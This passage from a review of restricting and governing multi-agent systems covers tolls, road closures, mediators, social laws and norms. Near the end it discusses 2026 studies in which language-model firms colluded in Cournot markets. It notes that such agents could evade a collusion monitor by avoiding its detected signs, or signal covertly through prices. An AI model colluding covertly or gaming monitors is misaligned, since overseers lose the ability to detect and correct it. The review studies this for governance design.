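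*How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) analyzes tolls when the authority can't return the money. If delays are linear and all drivers value money equally, congestion tolls like those in Δ-tolling never lower the total cost, and no other toll lowers it more than the best road closure does. The simulations used linear delays, so the poor result for tolls is close to what the theorem implies and is weak evidence about tolls in general.

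The next table shows how refunds change the results in the 17-to-15 network. One unit of toll is worth one unit of time to every driver, and the authority divides any revenue equally among all drivers.

| Rule | Share using the link | Average travel time | Time plus tolls, no refund | Time plus tolls, after refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All roads open | 100% | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Link closed | 0% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
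| Toll of 4 on the link | 0% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Toll of 3.5 on the link | 17% | 14.92 | 15.5 | 14.92 |
| Congestion tolls | 17% | 14.92 | 19 | 14.92 |

Congestion tolls without refunds are the worst rule in the table, worse even than leaving all roads open. Refunding the tolls makes them slightly better than the closure for every driver. The refunds account for the whole difference between 19 and 14.92.

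The table also shows that congestion tolls are awkward for this network. The link always takes 1, however many drivers use it, so its congestion toll is always zero. Oesterle and colleagues note that Δ-tolling has to discourage drivers from using the link by charging for the roads on either side. A direct toll of 4 on the link has the same effect as a closure, since nobody uses the link and so nobody pays. Cole and colleagues describe this solution for their version of the paradox. Both a direct toll and a closure require the authority to know which road causes the trouble.

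The case for tolls is stronger when delays are nonlinear. Cole and colleagues prove that in some networks with such delays, tolls do far better than any closure, even if the money is not refunded to drivers. The simulations used linear delays, for which closures compare best with tolls, but transport models commonly use steeper delays that rise with the fourth power of traffic.

Refunding toll revenue equally to everyone doesn't change anyone's choice of road, but it may not fully compensate drivers who end up on a slow one. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (2021) designs refunds that leave every driver at least as well off as without tolls. In one example with two roads, every trip takes 8 units of time before the toll. With a toll on one road, that road takes 4 and the other takes 10, so low-income drivers on the slow road must get a refund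 worth at least 2 units of their time. But drivers who know how the authority calculates refunds may take them into account when choosing a road. In this example, middle-income drivers can gain by changing roads together, which disrupts the intended outcome.

Closures raise no money, so they avoid the problems that come with toll revenue. But the people who needed the closed road lose time, and unlike toll revenue, that time can't be given back.

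### A ban cannot distinguish need

A ban acts like an infinite penalty, so it keeps every driver off the link, including one on the way to hospital who could save 4 units of time by using the link when it is empty. Under a toll of 4, that driver can still use it. A restrictor could exempt ambulances, but it would need information about every such case in advance.

A ban also can't directly reduce traffic on a road without stopping it entirely. Roughgarden's simplest example has two roads between the same places. One always takes 1 unit of time, and the other takes x units, where x is the share of drivers on it. When drivers choose for themselves, they all take the second road, and each trip takes 1 unit. The best routing puts half of them on each road, for an average of 0.75, but closing either road leaves everyone at 1. A toll equivalent to 0.5 units of time on the second road produces the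 best routing. If the authority divides the revenue equally among all drivers, each driver's travel time plus toll, minus the refund, falls to 0.75.

To get around this, Oesterle suggests that the restrictor could open a road to each car with a fixed probability, such as 30%. In the two-road example, opening the second road to a random half of the cars gives the same average of 0.75 without any payments. In the Braess network, opening the link to one car in six gives the same 14.92 as refunded tolls.

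Randomized bans are a serious alternative to tolls, and Oesterle and colleagues could have tested them in the same simulations. Such bans are fair on average, because every car has the same chance of using the link, but they ignore need. The hospital driver gets the link one time in six, as does someone with no reason to hurry. A toll favours drivers who are in a hurry, but it also favours rich drivers.

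### Closing parking spaces and lowering speeds

Restricting a resource is another way to get gradual effects without payments. Oesterle simulated drivers who choose between two car parks of ten spaces each, one slightly closer to most destinations. With all spaces open, too many drivers head for the closer car park and congest the road to it. Oesterle varied the number of open spaces in the closer car park from 0 to 10 and found that drivers did best, on average, with six. Drivers could still take any road, but having fewer spaces made the closer car park less attractive. This gives the designer eleven settings, compared with two when a road is either open or closed. However, predicting the effect requires knowing how drivers weigh walking against driving.

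Speed limits are closer to the restrictions in the Cournot market, because they cap a continuous action for everyone on the same stretch of road. In *Self-Regulating Cars* (2026), Bhardwaj, Asim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller that sets speed limits. In a detailed simulation of motorways near Mainz, Germany, the controller chooses one of three limits for each of 12 stretches every minute. Its reward rises with average speed and falls sharply when a stretch gets too crowded.

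The study reports 5% more throughput, 13% less delay and 3% fewer stops than with no control. These figures come from two controllers, one trained on heavy traffic and the other trained on light traffic and then used in heavy traffic without further training.

| | No control | Trained on heavy traffic | Trained on light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicles that finished their trip** | 2,227 | 2,338 | 2,292 |
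| **Average delay (seconds)** | 571 | 527 | 499 |
| **Total stops** | 65,425 | 71,552 | 63,723 |
| **Travel time per vehicle (seconds)** | 780 | 793 | 783 |

The controller that raised throughput by 5% also increased the number of stops by 9%. Neither controller reduced travel time per vehicle. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the raw delays aren't directly comparable, because the simulator measures delay against a free-flow time that depends on the speed limit. The gain in throughput is the most convincing result. Unlike the Mannheim experiments, it shows that a learned restriction can help on a realistic road layout.

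The experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues gives less evidence about self-interested agents, because its cars follow a fixed driving model and don't learn. When only a quarter of the cars obeyed the controller, 2,220 vehicles finished, no more than without control. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that cars that ignore the limits can gain an advantage, so the controller needs enforcement to work as a restrictor.

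### A mediator that agents may refuse

A mediator improves coordination without removing any options. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), each agent submits an action and says whether the mediator may replace it.

1. It calculates what each agent would get if all the submitted actions stood.
2. If at least two agents have delegated, it looks for new actions for them that leave none of them worse off than in step 1.
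3. Among these, it picks the actions with the highest total reward for the agents that delegated.

In the two-agent Braess table, the mediator does as well as the best uniform ban. If both agents submit b and delegate, the mediator has one play a and the other c, which gives them 2 each instead of the 1 each they would get from both playing b. Because it assigns the actions, it also avoids the coordination problem that remains under the ban. It can't choose the combination with a total of 5, because one agent would get 0. Unlike a uniform ban, it can also help in a prisoner's dilemma without leaving each agent only one option.

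Delegating an action is never worse than playing it directly when there are two agents, but it can be worse when there are more. In tests, reinforcement-learning agents playing a game about keeping a river clean always delegated, and they earned much more than with an older type of mediator, which punishes any agent that refuses to delegate.

The right to refuse also limits the damage from mistakes. When the mediator had a wrong model of the agents' rewards, agents stopped delegating, and total reward fell back to roughly its level without a mediator. Agents under a restrictor can't opt out of a bad rule, but a restrictor needs much less information than a mediator, which needs every agent's reward for every combination of actions.

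*From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games* proposes a measure of this kind of risk called the intervention cost, which is the most a mediator can worsen the outcome, compared with no intervention, if agents don't behave as expected. A similar measure would be useful for road closures. In the double network, closing both roads improves the outcome by 1 if the traffic runs from A to B, but worsens it by 1 if the traffic runs from 0 to 3.

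### Learning a toll or a closure

Tolls can also be learned, as Maheshwari and colleagues show with adaptive charges, and a learner can adjust them gradually. In the Braess network, raising the toll on the link from 1 to 2.5 reduces the share of drivers using it from 100% to 50% and the average travel time from 17 to 15.25. A restrictor that can only open or close the link cannot produce these intermediate results.

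## Restrictions as the rules of an institution

A road closure or a toll works only if someone has the power to impose it. The Mannheim papers treat restrictions as the rules of an institution. This idea comes from 1990s research on programs that share an environment but have different programmers.

### Social laws for robots

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposes coordinating agents through social laws, which forbid certain actions to every agent. It considers a building with many mobile robots, each with its own programmer. If a law requires every robot to keep to the right, none of them collide head-on, and each programmer can still choose their robot's route. Without a law, a single programmer could plan every robot's movements, but would have to redo the work whenever a robot joined or left. The robots could also negotiate whenever their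 paths crossed, but they might have to do so at every step.

The simplest of several traffic laws for robots on a square grid sends all the robots around one loop that passes through every point. It prevents collisions but leaves the robots no choice. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a robot that wants to go back one point has to travel 9,999 steps. A more flexible law sets up one-way streets, priority at junctions and special rules inside each block. The robots must be able to detect their immediate neighbours, and the grid must be large relative to the number of robots. A trip the length of one side of the grid then takes at most about three times as long as it would for a robot on its own.

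Formally, a social law is a list of pairs (a, φ), each forbidding action a in every state where condition φ holds. The same list applies to all agents, so a social law is close to what Oesterle calls a conditional restriction.

Its purpose, however, is to guarantee each agent access to a set of important states chosen by the designer, such as the places where robots collect and deliver goods. A law is "useful" if every agent can get from any of these states to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. This definition doesn't involve rewards or equilibria. In the Braess network, every driver reaches the destination with all roads open, so having no law at all is already useful in this sense. The only reason to close the link is to raise total reward.

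Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states. Their proof starts from the standard logic puzzle of making each variable true or false to satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z".

1. Each variable becomes two actions, "x" and "not x", and each of them works only if the law forbids the other.
2. Each clause becomes a step that agents must take to reach their goal. They can take it with any action named in the clause, provided that the action works.
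3. A law that lets agents take every step therefore gives values of true or false that satisfy every clause.

A fast method for finding useful laws would therefore also solve this puzzle quickly.

The problem is easier for some types of agent. One type has a state made up of a few separate components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, with only a few laws affecting each component. Another has few possible moves in each state, a fixed number of important states, and short, predictable plans for getting between them. If the number of important states can grow, or the plans can be long or unpredictable, the problem is NP-complete again.

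Slow calculations are acceptable in Shoham and Tennenholtz's approach because the designer does them only once, before the agents start. A restrictor that keeps changing its rules lacks this advantage.

### Laws that agents want to break

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys the laws, and leave open what happens if some don't. Tennenholtz (1998) points out in *Stable Social Laws* that when agents have different designers, some laws may be irrational to follow.

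Some laws need little enforcement. For example, a robot that expects all others to keep right has good reason to do the same. In the stag hunt, a ban on hunting hares leads both hunters to hunt the stag, and if the ban ended, neither would gain by being the only one to return to hares.

In the Cournot and Braess games, by contrast, either agent could gain by breaking the restriction while the other obeys it, so a restrictor can't get them to comply just by announcing it.

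An electronic institution is software through which agents have to interact, so it can enforce rules by controlling what they may do at each stage. In an electronic auction, for instance, the software could accept bids only while a lot is open. The idea goes back to Noriega's 1997 thesis on auctions, which took a fish market as its model.

According to Oesterle and colleagues, designers originally fixed all the rules of an electronic institution before the agents started. Around 2007, researchers developed "autonomic" institutions that revise their norms while the agents are running. Some use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best sets of norms found so far. Oesterle and colleagues knew of no earlier work that revised rules agents cannot break while the agents were running. For their restrictor, they borrowed only one feature of electronic institutions, the power to limit the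 actions available to agents.

### Rules and norms

An agent can break a norm, usually incurring a penalty, but it cannot break a rule because the system blocks the action. Oesterle and colleagues prefer rules when the agents are unknown. A norm affects only agents that take norms into account, and checking whether an agent does so requires access to its program. Agents may also weigh penalties very differently. In Oesterle's example, one agent has rewards between 0 and 10 and another has rewards between 100 and 1,000. A penalty large enough to influence the second agent would far outweigh the first agent's rewards.

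To set a penalty, the designer also has to know what agents gain by breaking the norm. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterring collusion:

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is a firm's extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that monitoring leads to a sanction, and S is the firm's expected loss if it does. In the Cournot market, two firms that agree to produce 27 each earn 162 more per round than they would in free competition. If monitoring catches them half of the time, the sanction must cost each firm at least 324. A minimum output would prevent the agreement without any estimate of this gain.

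Penalties can, however, account for differences between agents. In the system that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested, fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit in the round, with a minimum of $200. Tying fines to profit answers part of Oesterle's objection, but the institution has to know each firm's profit, and fines still have no effect on a program that ignores them.

Norms also leave room for exceptions. Suppose one rule forbids robots to stop at a junction and another forbids them to enter an occupied point. A robot at a junction whose exits are all occupied then has no permitted action. If these rules were norms, the robot could stop and accept the penalty. With unbreakable rules, the designer has to foresee the problem, as Shoham and Tennenholtz do by letting a robot stop when the one in front isn't moving. Oesterle cites Rotolo and van der Torre, who warn that building compliance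 into a system can be very hard and consider norms more suitable for open, distributed systems.

But norms with sanctions also need a platform that has power over the agents, because somebody must be able to collect fines and enforce suspensions. Suspension is the harshest sanction in the system of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. It forces a firm's output to zero, which leaves the firm only one action, so this sanction is itself a restriction. It differs from a rule mainly in that it follows evidence of a violation, while a rule blocks an action in advance.

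### Institutional rules for language-model agents

Three studies from 2026 test institutional rules on groups of language-model agents. The studies rely mainly on norms, which came from people, an automated search, or the agents themselves.

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used a search. Six agents in two teams gather resources on a small grid for building projects. Every ten turns, the game eliminates the agent that has contributed least. The group's score is

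0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict,

or zero if this is negative. A language model proposed changes to a list of written instructions for the agents, and the search favoured the lists with the highest scores over 30 rounds.

The best list scored 0.556, close to the maximum of 0.6 for a game in which only two agents can survive. General principles of being helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249. The search produced more concrete instructions, such as depositing resources immediately. Agents following them used 0.9% of their actions to communicate, compared with 62.2% under the general principles.

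Claude Opus 4.5 wrote instructions for this game that scored 0.332, but it had only one attempt, while the search could test and revise its instructions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a search would beat a person or a model that could also test and revise.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) tested whether instructions found by search still work when incentives change. In its public goods game, each of six agents gets 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by a fixed number and divides it equally among the agents. With a multiplier of 1.5, each token contributed returns 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.25 to the contributor, so agents have a reason to contribute nothing.

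One set of groups had no rules. In a second set, the agents proposed rules every ten turns and adopted them by majority vote. A third set followed instructions that a search had found for a multiplier of 1.5. The table shows the average scores over ten runs.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules by vote | Rules by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| **1.0** | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
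| **0.75** | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With a multiplier of 0.75, a group that contributes all 60 of its tokens gets back only 45. The instructions found by search still required agents to contribute everything and punish anyone who didn't, so these instructions went from best to worst. Agents who voted could see the multiplier and adopt suitable rules. This is good evidence that a fixed rule can become harmful when conditions change, although it comes from one game and one language model.

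Niranjani and colleagues also report that in 30 runs across three games, voting agents never proposed that agents pay to punish free riders. They attribute this to a reluctance to penalize fellow members. But only ten of the runs were public goods games, and the paper's examples of rules from the voting groups include a 5% penalty for low contributions, so the agents were willing to propose other kinds of penalties.

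The same study shows how much the results depend on the objective. In an 80-turn version of the grid game, searched rules had a "stability score" of 0.458 and voted rules about 0.319. With one elimination every ten turns, none of the six agents can last until the end, so even the higher-scoring group had no survivors, and its 0.458 is exactly what productivity alone contributes. In the third game, where pairs of agents traded, neither type of rule made a significant difference.

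Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote the rules for their Cournot markets themselves and tuned the settings in trial runs. Their institution sharply reduced severe collusion. It intervened in 81 of 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. When GPT-5 Mini ran the firms, a written ban without sanctions raised average collusion from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the full institution lowered it to 2.07.

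This is strong evidence that sanctions changed the firms' behaviour, but weaker evidence that buyers benefited. The monitor looked for firms that specialized in one good or dominated its market, and the study used the same two signs to measure collusion. Firms could learn to avoid these signs while keeping prices high. Total profits fell from about 79,800 to 66,800, but the fines account for an unknown part of the drop.

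None of the three studies trained a restrictor to impose rules that agents cannot break. In the capacity-sharing test described in the first section, agents could not break the cap of 30 units per request, but people chose that cap. In the two-good Cournot markets, a restrictor could require each firm to produce a minimum amount of both goods. This would stop firms from dividing the market completely, without fines.

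### Who can impose such rules

Oesterle's model assumes that enforcement is complete, that somebody has already chosen the objective, and that agents can't leave or act outside the system. The table shows how these assumptions apply to three settings.

| | Can the operator block actions? | Who chooses the objective? | Can agents leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trading platform** | yes, by rejecting orders | the platform or a regulator | yes, to another exchange |
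| **Road network** | partly | a public authority | partly, to other roads or transport |
| **Open network of software agents** | only on services it runs | nobody for the whole network | yes, often easily |

A trading platform fits the model most closely because orders are messages that the platform can reject. Oesterle and colleagues use the stock market as an example, since fast trading programs can cause extreme price movements. They want regulators to provide stability while leaving traders free to pursue profitable strategies.

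Choosing the objective is harder. Kiani asks whether a regulator in a banking crisis should minimize losses, bankruptcies or lost jobs, since these goals may require different rules. If a trading platform's restrictor aimed only for stable prices, it could succeed by forbidding all trades. Traders could also move to another exchange, and the restrictor would then measure a calmer market even if the same trades continued elsewhere.

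Unlike a barrier across a road, a speed limit doesn't physically stop drivers from breaking it. In the simulation of learned speed limits near Mainz, the gain in throughput disappeared when only a quarter of the cars obeyed. An authority that measures travel times only on main roads might also mistake a shift of traffic onto residential streets for an improvement.

In an open network of software agents, all three assumptions fail. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that such networks have no authority that everyone trusts, that privacy and legal limits make it hard to keep a central record, and that agents can send hidden signals through ordinary actions such as setting prices. A restrictor could still govern a single marketplace within the network, but agents could switch to a competing one.

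The option to leave limits which restrictions can last. In the Braess game, if only one agent is forbidden to play b, that agent gets nothing and would leave if it could earn 1 elsewhere. If both are forbidden to play b, agents that coordinate would stay. The option to leave therefore protects agents from bad rules, much as the right to refuse a mediator does, but agents that can't leave need some other protection.

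### Criteria for good governance

Oesterle lists several criteria for good governance. The goal should be clear, agents or outside observers should be able to understand how the restrictor works, and they should consider it fair. The restrictor should also react to unforeseen changes. If it has to learn, it matters how quickly it learns and whether it is certain to reach the best policy. Oesterle proposes combining all the relevant criteria in the restrictor's objective.

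This can't work for transparency in Oesterle's model, because the objective depends only on the system's states and the agents' actions. Suppose two restrictors always impose the same restrictions, but one follows a one-line rule and the other uses a neural network that nobody can interpret. Both would score the same on the objective, although only the first is transparent. Somebody outside the training process has to judge transparency.

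Oesterle also argues for restricting agents as little as possible. Part of the case is ethical, because limits on people's freedom need a justification. In practice, heavy restrictions make a system less attractive to join, and a central program may not be able to match what many agents achieve by each solving their own problem. Oesterle adds that high social welfare is impossible without autonomy if the restrictor doesn't know the agents' preferences. "Impossible" is too strong, because a restrictor that observes total reward could in principle try every combination of actions, though this would take far too long in large systems.

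The preference for light restrictions goes back to *Minimal Social Laws*, in which Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for useful laws with as few constraints as possible. Such laws make it easier for an agent to change its behaviour when its abilities or goals change, without interfering with others. However, as with the gap and the cap in the Cournot market, the number of forbidden actions doesn't measure how much useful choice agents lose.

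### Rules that change while agents rely on them

The public goods game shows why rules may have to change, but agents also benefit from stable rules. Shoham and Tennenholtz describe a trade-off in which a stricter law leaves an agent fewer actions but lets it rely more on the effects of those that remain. A robot can plan tomorrow's route because it knows that the others will still keep right. *Choosing Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) also fixes the law before the agents start. A restrictor that changes its rules during operation also removes options, but gives agents less certainty. Oesterle acknowledges that restriction policies trained by reinforcement learning are hard to interpret and can change unpredictably.

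In Oesterle's model, an agent observes only which actions it may take at the current step. To plan ahead, it also needs to know what the restrictor would allow in other situations and how long the restrictor's policy will last. To contest a rule, the agent's owner needs to know the reason for it and who can overturn it. If the restrictor is a trained network, the only available reason may be that similar restrictions worked well in training. Oesterle warns that responsibility also becomes unclear, since the fault for a bad outcome may lie with the agent, the rules or the designers. The framework assumes that whoever runs the restrictor doesn't abuse this power and that all agents agree on the common good.

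A rule's form partly determines how easily people can contest it. A rule such as "the middle road is closed" is easy to understand even if a neural network learned it, and drivers can contest it by comparing travel times with the road open and closed. A policy that gives agents different options in each of thousands of states is much harder to contest.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their institution publishes its rules and penalties before each run, together with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, and it keeps a permanent record of every sanction. Anyone with access to the record can check whether a fine followed the published rules.

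A restrictor could similarly publish each version of its policy and keep it fixed for an announced period. This might be only a small constraint on a road network, where the restrictor already has to keep each rule in place for a while to learn its effect. It would work less well on a stock market, where a crash could be over before the next version takes effect. In either case, the right to object would mean little unless someone other than the restrictor could suspend or overturn a rule.
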